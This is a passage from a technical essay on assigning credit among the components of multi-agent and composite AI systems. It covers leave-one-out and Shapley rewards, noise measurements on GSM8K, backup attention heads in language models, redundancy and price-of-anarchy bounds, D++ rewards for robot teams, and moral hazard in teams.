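| Team score minus its average given component 2's answer (resampling) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Removal gives lower variance than the plain team score, but subtracting a constant gives much lower variance still. Without component 1, the score would be 0 or 1 depending on component 2's answer, but in the real team that answer changes the expected score by only 0.2, so the removal baseline overcorrects. Removal gives a much better baseline in a team of nine similar components, because removing one barely changes the team.

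### Measured noise on school maths problems

Ben-Gal and Tong tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with three components. Each was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with its own prompt and its own small set of trainable weights. Before training, the components each solved between 51% and 61% of the problems. For each problem, every component wrote four answers. These formed four sets of three, and a router submitted one answer from each set. Training used only the grades of the submitted answers. The algorithm subtracted the average of a component's other three signals from each of its signals, so the shared reward already had a simple baseline.

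The table shows the average squared size of an update, relative to its value under a shared reward on the same answers. A value below 1 means less noise than under the shared reward.

| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution by removal | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated contribution by removal | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |

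The exact contribution averaged 0.37 over both stages, but calculating it requires grades for the answers that the router did not submit. The estimated contribution fills in those grades with predictions. When the router submits an answer, the method corrects its prediction by the error divided by the answer's chance of selection. Suppose the router favours component 1 and gives each of the others a 2% chance. If the router submits an answer from one of the others that has a predicted score of 0.6 but is wrong, the correction is −0.6/0.02 = −30. Without component 1, that answer would have a 50% chance of selection, so component 1's credit changes by 15 points on a task scored from 0 to 1. Such cases became more extreme as the router became more confident during training.

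The hybrid signal leaves this division out of the baseline and predicts whether an answer is right from the percentage of other answers to the same problem that give the same final number. It is no longer an unbiased estimate of a component's contribution, so it would be a poor basis for payments, but it is still gradient-correct. Its noise averaged 0.73 over both stages, and 0.70 on a second set of maths problems. The benefit was small for the component the router chose most often (0.93 after training). The hybrid was noisier than a shared reward, at 1.10, when it used the router's own learned predictions instead of the agreement measure.

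The advantage also reversed when signals were divided by their group's standard deviation, as in the popular training algorithm GRPO. The hybrid's noise was then 1.92 times that of the shared reward. This standardisation scales small signals back up. For example, if all four submitted answers are right, the shared reward produces no update, but the hybrid might give signals of 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, which standardisation turns into about +1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2.

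Nine of the 11 predictions that the authors recorded before these measurements held. One failure concerned the gradients, where a quantity that should average zero did not for one component. The authors corrected for this after seeing the data, which changed the noise ratios by less than 2%. The other failed prediction was that the bias of winner-take-all would be detectable.

### Training with three and nine components

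Lower noise did not improve training with three components. Over seven 500-update runs, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the estimated contribution, but these differences could be due to chance. All four predictions about training failed. After five runs, the hybrid had appeared to beat the estimated contribution (p = 0.007), but in one of the two remaining planned runs, a component trained on the hybrid fell from 54% accuracy to 22%, and the hybrid's lead disappeared.

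A shared reward becomes noisier relative to a removal signal as the team grows. Before the larger experiment, Ben-Gal and Tong measured an estimated removal signal based on agreement between answers. For one of the two trained roles, the ratio of its noise to that of the shared reward was 0.41 with three components, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine.

They then built 21 teams of nine. Three members of each team did not learn. The other six were three identical copies of each of two components, and each of the three copies learned from a different signal: the shared reward, winner-take-all or the removal estimate. The team's luck affected all the copies equally, so comparing them isolates the signal's effect. The router chose at random, which kept the removal estimate's corrections small and removed the bias of winner-take-all. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points,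 and how many copies ended more than five points below where they started.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate | Collapsed copies, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6, 3 and 3 of 6 |
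| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6, 6 and 5 of 6 |

In the main test, which covered the three lowest rates, the removal estimate beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). It also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.071), so the prediction that it would do better than winner-take-all failed.

Much of the average gap comes from the third learning rate, where the shared reward began to break down. At 0.00001, the best rate for the shared reward, the removal estimate led by about two points, which was within chance. When each signal used its own best rate, the lead was 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 20. The removal estimate's clearest benefit is therefore that it tolerates larger learning steps. The random router also made estimation unusually easy. With a learned router and six components, the estimate's noise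 relative to the shared reward rose from 0.18 early in training to 0.93 later.

### The cost of each rule

The table gives the number of extra runs needed for each attempt if every group of components requires a run of its own.

| Rule | Extra runs for n components | 8 components | 20 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | n | 8 | 20 |
| Shapley value from ten random orders | up to 10(n − 1) + 1 | 71 | 191 |
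| Exact Shapley value or core | 2ⁿ − 1 | 255 | 1,048,575 |

Some systems allow shortcuts for measuring marginal contribution. When a router chooses among answers the components have already produced, removing a component only means choosing again among the rest. If an answer key is available, the designer can score every possible group without running a model again. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* similarly scores each group on the combined list of its members' claims. This takes little compute, but it still counts any claim that a member made only after reading a message from someone outside the group.

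Another option is to train a critic to predict the team score from random subsets of the components' outputs, so that one network covers every subset. As with any predicted baseline that doesn't depend on the component's own output, its errors would distort the rewards but not the average update.

Designers can also save exact reruns for the cases where they matter most. Ben-Gal and Tong show that reruns should be more frequent where the estimate is likely to be wrong, the component's update is large and the rerun takes little compute. In a test on stored answers where a quarter of the cases could be checked, a practical version of this rule left 24% as much error as random checking did.

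When there is no shortcut, the fair comparison is with a shared reward averaged over more attempts, using the same total computation. Averaging k independent attempts divides the variance by k. Leave-one-out credit for three components takes four runs per attempt, so it is worthwhile only if its variance is below a quarter of the shared reward's. In the three-component experiment, the exact contribution had 0.26 to 0.48 times the shared reward's variance, so it would not have met that threshold if each removal had needed a full rerun. With nine components, the threshold is a tenth, and the exact contribution had 0.02 times the shared reward's variance. Rerunning only the last stages of a pipeline takes less computation than a full attempt, which makes the threshold easier to meet.

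## Redundant components and whether zero credit is a fault

A redundant component can have a leave-one-out value of zero. It is a mistake to treat the zero as proof that the component's work is worthless, or to remove several such components at once. But the zero can help a team by giving a component a reason to stop repeating another's work.

### What duplication does to measured credit

Jiang and colleagues describe a larger version of the duplicate pair, in which three agents give the same perfect answer to a question worth 14 points. The leave-one-out rule gives each of them 0, and the Shapley value gives each 14/3, or about 4.7.

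Partial overlap has a milder version of the same effect. In the paper's main experiment, three agents worked on separate parts of 50 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical questions that each come with a list of points a good answer should cover. With only three agents, the team could score every possible group and calculate exact Shapley values. On one question, agents A, B and C had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0, and leave-one-out values of 0, 8 and 0. The paper presents this as a case without redundancy, but overlap would produce exactly these numbers. If A and B both covered items worth 6 points, and only B covered items worth another 8, the Shapley value would split the 6 points between them, while the leave-one-out rule would credit neither agent for those points.

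The team then gave every agent an exact clone, which reduces all leave-one-out values to zero. With clones, the leave-one-out values differed from the Shapley values by an average of 21.18 points per question, summed over the agents, compared with 15.08 without clones. So even in a workflow designed to divide the work, leave-one-out credit was only about 30% closer to the Shapley values than a rule that gives everyone zero. These distances don't show whether leave-one-out or Shapley credit is right.

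### Shapley credit from a single run

Jiang and colleagues propose a way to share credit for overlapping work without rerunning the system. Their Semantic Shapley Value comes from the transcript of one run, in four steps:

1. Grade the final answer and list the items that earned points.
2. Have a language model trace each item back through the transcript to the messages it came from.
3. Write down which sets of agents would have been enough to produce the item, and drop any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
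4. Divide the item's points among the agents by the Shapley formula.

In one of their examples, a diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agent C reached it directly, and agents A and B reached it together by another route. Write x = 1 for an agent that is present and x = 0 for one that is absent. The diagnosis then appears whenever

x_A x_B + x_C − x_A x_B x_C = 1.

The members of each term share its value equally, so A and B receive 10 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1.67 each, and C receives 10 × (1 − 1/3) = 6.67. A prescription worth 20 points needs A, B and a fourth agent, D, so each of them receives 6.67 for it. In total, A and B receive 8.33 each, and C and D receive 6.67 each. Under leave-one-out credit, A, B and D would receive 20 each, and C would receive nothing because A and B can reach the diagnosis without it.

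The third step separates duplicates from agents that add nothing, which the leave-one-out rule cannot do. Suppose agent B finds some evidence, C rephrases it, and E writes the answer. B and E are enough without C, so the method drops the set of all three and gives C no credit.

On the 50 medical questions, the method's ranking of the agents correlated at 0.81 with the exact Shapley ranking, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out credit. The method used 13.7 model calls per question, a quarter of the 54.8 that leave-one-out used. These results exclude items that the grading model graded inconsistently.

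A typical error of the method is to miss an overlap. In one case, agent A wrote that a patient's ulcers should raise strong suspicion of a particular skin infection, and agent B diagnosed it. Either statement was enough to earn the 7 points, but the tracing model accepted only A's wording. A therefore received all 7 points, when each agent should have received 3.5.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the credits with the damage caused by corrupting each agent's output in four other workflows. The average correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong corruption, and 0.81 when they removed the agent instead. The credits did not match the damage in a workflow whose last agent only merged and formatted the others' work. That agent earned little credit, but corrupting its output caused a large loss.

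Because the method reads only what happened in one run, it cannot credit a backup that would have stepped in but was never needed.

### Backups inside a language model

Much of the evidence on hidden backups comes from experiments that delete parts of a single language model. These parts learn together from one objective, without separate rewards, but the deletion test works the same way.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a block of neurons. The heads and neurons add their outputs to a running total, from which the model calculates a score for every possible next word. Researchers compare how much a part adds directly to a word's score with how far that score falls when they delete the part. If the fall is smaller than the direct contribution, later parts have made up for some of the loss.

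In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) knocked out one layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete played. When they knocked out a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some training methods encourage backups to develop by switching off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without them. The team warned against concluding that a part is unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

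The effect is less regular for smaller parts and more varied text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families after deleting single attention heads. The amount of repair varied widely from word to word, and deleting a head sometimes improved the prediction. They estimate that perhaps 30% of the repair needs no backup component, because it comes from a step that rescales the running total and so amplifies whatever remains after a deletion.

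Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a case with known backups. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the small model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of that prediction, and eight others serve as backups. With all the heads intact, "Mary" scores 2.57 points higher than "John". Deleting the three main heads reduces this margin only to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

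Gong's team tested how well different scores distinguish the eight backups from the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting one head at a time scored 0.60. Deleting the three main heads first, then measuring how much more each remaining head mattered, scored 0.94. The team also proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement taken on the intact model. An engineer who finds a component with zero credit can run the same check by removing any components that might be doing its job and measuring again. This takes about twice as many runs as leave-one-out scoring.

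Researchers disagree about whether these parts are really backups that switch on when the main signal is deleted. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them push against the signal all the time, so deleting it also removes that push. They tested this by gradually varying the signal's strength in four models judging whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, as parts that are always active would, and showed no sign of switching on. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. The researchers had selected parts with a visible link to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

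The parts are substitutes under both explanations, because each adds less when the main signal is present. But a part that opposes the signal can have a negative leave-one-out value and still reduce the loss when the main part fails.

Single deletions also mislead for larger parts of a model, sometimes overstating their importance and sometimes understating it. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) compares the damage from removing several groups of layers together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap between the two grew from 21% of the joint damage when two groups were removed to 50% when six were. Among groups that were not critical by themselves, nearby groups tended to compensate for each other's removal, but this effect almost disappeared when they were more than about 10 layers apart.

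*Accordion* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised prediction error by amounts that sum to 24.65 units, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. The single deletions overstated the joint value, as they do for a complementary pair.

If single scores are unreliable for group decisions, methods that consider groups should be better at removing many parts. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) scores layers by a game-theoretic estimate of their contribution. In most settings, its pruned models predicted text at least as well as those from other layer-removal methods, and the advantage grew as more layers were removed. The comparison did not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, so it supports the prediction only indirectly.

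### How low credit can lead to a bad decision

Suppose a system has two search tools, each of which fails on 10% of questions, and their failures are independent. One tool alone scores 0.9, and both together score 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The leave-one-out rule gives each tool 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09, and the Shapley value gives each (0.9 + 0.09)/2 = 0.495. An operator who removes every component with a leave-one-out credit below 0.1 would delete both tools and lose 0.99, although the two credits add up to 0.18.

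Removing both tools because of these scores is a mistake, since each score measures the effect of removing one tool alone. If the operator removes one tool and measures again, the other's leave-one-out value rises to 0.9, and the operator keeps it.

The Shapley value can mislead in the other direction when components cost money. Suppose each tool costs 0.3 per question to run:

| Tools kept | Score | Running cost | Score minus cost |
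|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| one | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tool's Shapley value of 0.495 is higher than its cost, so an operator who compares the two would keep both tools, for a net value of 0.39. Leave-one-out values, recalculated after each removal, would lead the operator to keep only one, which is the best choice. They also give the right incentive to outside suppliers who pay their own running costs. With both tools in place, each supplier earns 0.09 and spends 0.3, so each has a reason to leave. Once one leaves, the other earns 0.9 and has a reason to stay. However, both may leave if each decides before hearing of the other's decision.

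The leave-one-out value also depends on whether the tools fail at the same time. If both rely on the same search engine and always fail together, the pair scores 0.9, the same as one tool alone. The leave-one-out value then drops from 0.09 to 0, which is correct because neither tool works when the other fails. The Shapley value barely changes, from 0.495 to 0.45.

A more serious problem arises when the test includes none of the failures that a backup is there to cover. Suppose the main tool breaks down once in 1,000 runs. A test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no breakdown, and the backup's measured leave-one-out value is then zero. If a breakdown without a backup would do as much harm as 500 successful runs do good, the backup is worth half a successful run per run, on average. The Shapley value from the same test would give the backup half the credit, which might keep it from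 being removed, but it would give just as much to a backup that always broke down along with the main tool.

Redundancy also weakens the training signal. If the two tools succeed independently with probabilities p and q, the team's score is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which rises with p at the rate 1 − q. When the second tool is 90% reliable, improving the first raises the score by only a tenth as much as it would if the first worked alone. The leave-one-out rule and a shared reward both give the first tool this weak signal. The signal is accurate for the current team, but if the main tool is later removed, the backup may be poorly trained.

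### How zero credit can improve a team's work

Now suppose two components can each choose between two tasks, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.4. A second component on the same task adds nothing. Equal sharing splits a task's value among the components that chose it, and the Shapley value gives the same split here.

| Choices | Team score | Equal sharing | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on the task worth 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
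| one on each task | 1.4 | 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.4 |
| both on the task worth 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |

If both start on the better task, equal sharing keeps them there, because switching would cut either one's reward from 0.5 to 0.4. The leave-one-out rule gives each of them 0 for staying and 0.4 for switching, so one moves to the other task and the team's score rises from 1 to 1.4. The customers in the bar problem crowded together under equal sharing for the same reason.

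A shared reward also encourages the switch, since it pays the component 1.4 instead of 1.

The components need to take turns, however. If both switch at once for the 0.4 reward, they duplicate each other on the worse task and the score falls to 0.4. This is the same problem as deleting both search tools at once.

### Where the components settle

In game theory, a potential function is a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as any component's own reward when that component alone changes what it does. Under the leave-one-out rule, the team's score is a potential function, because the score without component i does not depend on what i does.

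This has two useful consequences when each component has a finite number of choices. First, the best assignment of tasks is an equilibrium, meaning that no component can gain by changing its choice alone. Second, if components take turns making changes that raise their own rewards, each change also raises the team's score, so the process must eventually stop.

Under equal sharing, the components also eventually stop moving between tasks, but their moves increase a different quantity. It counts a task's full value for the first component on it, half for the second, a third for the third, and so on. In the example, this quantity is 1.5 when both components are on the better task and 1.4 when they are on separate tasks. The best assignment, which puts them on separate tasks, is therefore not an equilibrium.

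The leave-one-out rule can still leave a team stuck with a score below its best. Suppose retriever 1 can search a news archive worth 1 or a patent database worth 0.99, and retriever 2 can search the same news archive or a forum worth 0.01. If retriever 1 searches the news and retriever 2 searches the forum, the team scores 1.01. Retriever 2 would earn nothing by switching to the news, and retriever 1 would lose 0.01 by switching to patents, so neither switches. But if retriever 1 searched patents and retriever 2 searched the news, the team would score 1.99. The team would get stuck in the same way if both retrievers were rewarded with the team's score.

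Equal sharing gets the team out of this trap because it rewards duplication. When retriever 2 joins the news search, it receives 0.5 and retriever 1's reward falls to 0.5. Retriever 1 therefore moves to patents, where it receives 0.99, and the team reaches its best score.

There is a limit to how bad such traps can be. If the score is submodular and extra work never lowers it, every equilibrium under the leave-one-out rule reaches at least half of the best possible score. Let W be the score at an equilibrium and W* the best possible score. The argument is short:

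1. At an equilibrium, each component earns at least as much as it would by switching to its task in the best assignment.
2. Because the components are substitutes, their current rewards add up to at most W.
3. If the team could add all the work from the best assignment to its current work, the score would rise by at least W* − W. Substitutes add more to a smaller group, so the rewards for switching one at a time also add up to at least W* − W.
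4. Therefore W ≥ W* − W, which means that W is at least half of W*.

The two retrievers reach 1.01/1.99, or about 51%. As the differences of 0.01 shrink towards zero, the ratio approaches one half, so no better guarantee is possible for submodular scores in general.

### Rules that pay duplicates something

In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) calculated the price of anarchy, the ratio of the worst equilibrium score to the best possible score, for many rules for rewarding duplicates. In covering problems, a task's value counts once, however many components work on it. A rule specifies the fraction f(k) of a task's value that each component receives when k of them choose it. A component working alone receives the full value, so f(1) = 1. For two or more components, the leave-one-out rule sets f(k) = 0 and equal sharing sets f(k) = 1/k.

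For a team of at most n components, the worst ratio is 1/(1 + M), where M is the largest value, over all k from 1 to n − 1, of these three expressions:

- (k + 1)f(k + 1) − 1
- k f(k) − f(k + 1)
- k f(k + 1)

For the leave-one-out rule, M is always 1, so the ratio is 1/2. For equal sharing, M is (n − 1)/n, so the ratio is n/(2n − 1). The best rule is the list of fractions that minimizes M.

| Largest team size | Leave-one-out | Equal sharing | Best rule |
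|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.632 |
| no limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

The last figure for the best rule is 1 − 1/e. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher ratio for submodular problems in general, even with central control.

In large teams, the best rule gives each of two duplicates about 42% of the task's value and each of three about 25%. These rewards are less than an equal share but well above zero. Some reward for duplication helps teams escape traps like the one with the two retrievers, but too much keeps components crowded on the same task.

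A rule with a better worst case can still do worse for some teams. With two components, the rule with the best worst case is the same as equal sharing, so in the task-choice example it leaves both components on the better task. The leave-one-out rule reaches the best score in that example.

Typical cases are also much milder than the worst ones. Paccagnan and Marden simulated ten vehicles choosing among targets. Each vehicle had an 80% chance of hitting its target. Duplication had some value, because a second vehicle on the same target raised the chance of a hit to 96%. They checked every combination of choices to find the worst equilibrium in each of 100,000 random problems.

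| Rule | Guaranteed ratio | Lowest ratio in 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal sharing | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The leave-one-out rule and equal sharing differed by only three percentage points in their lowest results, while the best rule beat equal sharing by about six points.

Components that learn by trial and error may never settle on fixed choices. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) shows that guarantees of this kind also cover the average result of "no-regret" learners, which over time do about as well as they would have with any single fixed choice. The usual proof technique gives exact answers only when the rewards add up to the team's score, which leave-one-out rewards generally do not, so the paper develops a more general technique. The usual training methods for language models do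 not guarantee no-regret learning, so these ratios are a guide to the incentives but may not hold for a trained system.

Rewarding duplicates also requires the operator to recognise when two components do the same task. It gives outside suppliers a reason to submit extra copies of a component.

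## Complementary components and whether they are paid too little or too much

Components that need each other can get too little or too much credit, depending on how many of them are working. Suppose a task worth 1 needs three components at once, and extra components add nothing.

| Components at work | Team score | Leave-one-out payment to each | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
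| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a task needs three components and only one or two are working, removing one makes no difference because the score is already 0, so none of them gets credit. With exactly three working, removing any of them brings the score down to 0, so each is credited with the full score and the credits add up to three times what the team produced. Complements are therefore undercredited while a partner is missing or untrained, but overcredited once the team is complete. Too little credit can stop a team from ever learning the task, while too much matters only if someone has to fund the credits.

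### Tasks that need several components at once

Robotics researchers call a task tightly coupled if it gives a reward only when several robots take the right action at the same time. Zerbel and Tumer's *The Power of Suggestion* gives the example of a large table that takes at least three robots to move. A robot that tries to lift it before the others is doing the right thing but gets no reward.

If each robot tries to lift on 10% of attempts, independently of the others, three robots lift together on average once in 1,000 attempts, and six robots once in a million. A shared reward doesn't help, because the team's score is also 0 on all other attempts.

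### Imagined partners

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed giving a component credit for what it could achieve with more partners like itself. With G for the team's score and z for what everyone actually did, the reward is

D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n extra copies of i) − G(z)] / n.

Dividing by n makes the reward larger when fewer partners are missing, so a component can distinguish a task that lacks one partner from one that lacks five. Setting n = −1 removes i, and the formula then gives the ordinary difference reward.

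Extra copies add nothing once the team is complete, so the method needs both rewards. Zerbel and Tumer set out the procedure:

1. Calculate the difference reward, and the D++ reward with one copy for every other member of the team.
2. If the D++ reward is not the larger of the two, use the difference reward.
3. Otherwise, add copies one at a time and use the first D++ reward that is higher than the one before it.

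For example, suppose three rovers explore a planet, and a site worth 10 needs all three to observe it at once.

| Rovers at the site | Difference reward | D++ with one copy | D++ with two copies | Reward used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A rover that arrives first now receives a reward of 5 instead of 0, which reinforces returning until the others learn to join it.

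Rahmattalabi and her co-authors tested this with 12 simulated rovers and 10 sites. Each site needed three rovers in one experiment and six in another. Each rover had a population of small neural networks. The training program mutated the networks, put them into random teams and kept those with the highest rewards. D++ outperformed both the difference reward and the shared reward. It also outperformed them in teams of nine with several types of rover. There, a site needed either one rover of each of three types, or three of one type and one of each of the others.

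Copies of an agent are not always useful partners for it. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019) tested a mixed team of rovers in which plain D++ and the shared reward both failed to produce coordination. In the paper's version of D++, each rover tracks which types of imagined partner have led to a reward and chooses those types more often, but it still sometimes tries the others because different sites need different partners.

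The experiment had 10 rovers and 18 sites according to the set-up description, but 18 rovers and 10 sites according to the results captions. Each site needed three rovers at once. Learning which partners to imagine improved the team's score by over 40% compared with choosing them at random, and the method still scored higher with up to 15 types of rover. A strong but wrong initial belief about which types were useful stopped rovers from learning which partners to imagine.

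Most composite AI systems resemble these mixed teams. A planner needs a solver, and a second planner would not help it. The closest equivalent of an imagined partner would be a stronger solver used in place of the actual one during training. The experiments used small networks to steer simulated rovers, so they are only weak evidence of how well this would work with language models.

### Waiting for help that never comes

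D++ can reward a component for waiting when it could do something useful. Suppose a rover can earn the team 1 point by observing a small site alone, or it can go to a site worth 10 points that needs six rovers. If it goes to the large site and no others join it, adding five imagined copies of it would complete the task, so its reward is 10/5 = 2. Its reward at the small site is only 1, so it waits at the large site and the team loses a point.

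Dividing by n has the same effect as assuming that help arrives with probability 1/n, which is 20% here. If each of the other five rovers independently came half the time, all five would come only about 3% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 0.3 on average.

Zerbel and Tumer's results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. They placed six rovers in a world with two sites, worth 10 and 4, and each site needed all six rovers. With the difference reward and the shared reward, the rovers failed in all 30 runs. With D++, they succeeded in some runs, but in most they split between the two sites and completed neither. Under D++, each rover could earn credit at either site, regardless of which one its teammates had chosen.

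Their remedy is a supervisor that chooses the imagined partners. At sites it favours, the supervisor suggests partners that would complete the task. At other sites it suggests "null partners", which do nothing, so waiting there earns nothing. In an easier world with three rovers, this brought the team to the better site in all 30 runs. But when the supervisor favoured the worse site, the team went there in 83% of runs. The method therefore depends on someone knowing in advance which joint plan is best.

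An older technique, potential-based reward shaping, encourages partial progress without paying for waiting. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), such as how close the rovers are to a site, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. A rover gains a bonus by approaching the site and loses it by leaving, but earns nothing extra by standing still. Zerbel and Tumer note that this kind of shaping leaves the equilibria of the game unchanged. D++ has no such guarantee, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changing the game while appearing to speed up learning as the main danger of adaptive rewards in cooperative teams.

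Other methods avoid imagined partners. *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems* (Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer) starts with tasks that need few agents and gradually raises the number, and *CCL* (2025) generates the intermediate tasks automatically. Because training ends on the real task, the final reward does not depend on hypothetical help. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives agents a bonus for repeatedly influencing the same part of their surroundings together. In a task with two boxes, agents with the bonus moved both, while agents without it spread their efforts and hardly moved either.

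Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, reward a rover by comparing how its latest and previous observations fit with what its teammates are observing. They tested this on teams of three to six rovers, with a single distant site that needed the whole team. Rovers with this bonus learned to observe the site together, while rovers rewarded only for varying their own observations failed.

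It is not clear why the bonus worked. According to the paper, an observation that fits the team's joint behaviour better should earn more, but the printed algorithm reverses the sign before awarding the bonus. The bonus is also always positive, so a rover can still earn something without partners. The experiments did not include D++, so they don't show whether the bonus works better than D++.

### A trap under every rule

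Even when all the components are present and competent, a team can get stuck at a low score because no component gains by changing first. Suppose two components exchange messages in an old format and score 0.5. They would score 1 if both switched to a new format, but 0 if only one did. Either component alone would also score 0.

| Formats in use | Shared reward | Leave-one-out payment to each | Shapley payment to each |
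|---|---|---|---|
| both old | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| one old, one new | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both new | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three rules penalize the first component to switch. The leave-one-out rule and a shared reward give identical payments here, so replacing the first with the second would change nothing.

Training can still reach the new format if the components try it often enough. If component 2 uses it with probability q, then under a shared reward the new format earns component 1 an average of q and the old one earns 0.5(1 − q), so the new format is better only when q is above one third. If both components start by using it 20% of the time, both learn to abandon it.

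*A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby and Tumer, 2015) proves that difference rewards do better than a shared reward in traps like this. In its model, a choice becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward relative to the average reward. But the theorem only compares the two rewards, and the better choice can still disappear under both. In the example, one round of the model reduces the use of the new format from 20% to 11% with the shared reward and to 17% with the difference reward.

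Most of that improvement comes from a constant that Colby and Tumer add to every difference reward. The constant equals the highest possible score and keeps the rewards positive, but it also makes the relative gaps between them smaller, which slows all change. Adding the same constant to the shared reward would slow the decline slightly more, to 17.6%.

A D++-style reward escapes this trap. If component 1 switches alone, an imagined partner that uses the new format would raise the score from 0 to 1, so the switch earns 1, compared with 0.5 for keeping the old format. But if the real partner is an outside service that accepts only the old format, component 1 learns to send messages that its partner cannot read. An owner who controls both components can more simply switch both at once and measure the score.

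### When overpayment matters

Giving a complete team of complements too much total credit does no harm in training, but it matters when credit entitles components to something scarce. If one unit of credit entitles a component to 100 hours of computing time, the complementary pair can claim 200 hours for a result that brought in 100. Some companies already pay by contribution. Parallel's *Introducing Index* describes a scheme, launched in May 2026, that pays websites when AI agents use their content, based on an estimate of each source's Shapley value.

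Contributors also have costs, which the operator may not know. Suppose the pair produces a value of 1, and taking part costs the first component 0.6 and the second 0.2.

| Rule | Payments | Profits if both take part | Result | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.1 and 0.3 | component 1 leaves and output falls to 0 | 1 if both stay |
| Split based on costs | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.1 | both stay | 1 |
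| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.8 | both stay | 2 |

The Shapley value gives each component half because they contribute equally, but component 1 needs more than half to break even. The 0.7 and 0.3 split keeps both components, but an operator has to know roughly what each one spends to choose it. If the costs were swapped, the same split would lose component 2. No fixed split of 1 works in both cases, because each component would need at least 0.6, for a total of at least 1.2.

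Leave-one-out payments keep both components whichever one has the higher cost, but the operator loses 1. Halving the payments would balance the budget but bring back the equal split that component 1 rejects. Full payments can also sustain a team that costs more than it produces. If the costs were 0.6 and 0.7, each component would still profit from a payment of 1, although together they would spend 1.3 to produce 1.

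### Why a balanced budget weakens incentives

Economists have studied this conflict since *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982), which analysed teams whose members choose how hard to work. Suppose two members produce the sum of their efforts, and an effort of a costs a²/2. A small increase in effort adds 1 to output per unit of effort and costs about a per unit, so the best effort is 1 each. If they split the output equally, each keeps only half of what extra effort produces and chooses an effort of 0.5, so total output falls from 2 to 1.

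More complicated ways of dividing the output do not solve the problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the details of Holmstrom's proof, which applies when the manager can observe only the team's total output:

1. Start from the best effort levels, and suppose one member works slightly less, so that output falls by a small amount ε.
2. At the best levels, the last bit of effort costs as much as it produces, so the member saves about ε.
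3. The manager cannot tell who worked less. To deter all n members, the rule must cut everyone's pay by at least about ε, or nε in total.
4. If payments always add up to the output, total pay falls by only ε, which is too little when n is greater than 1.

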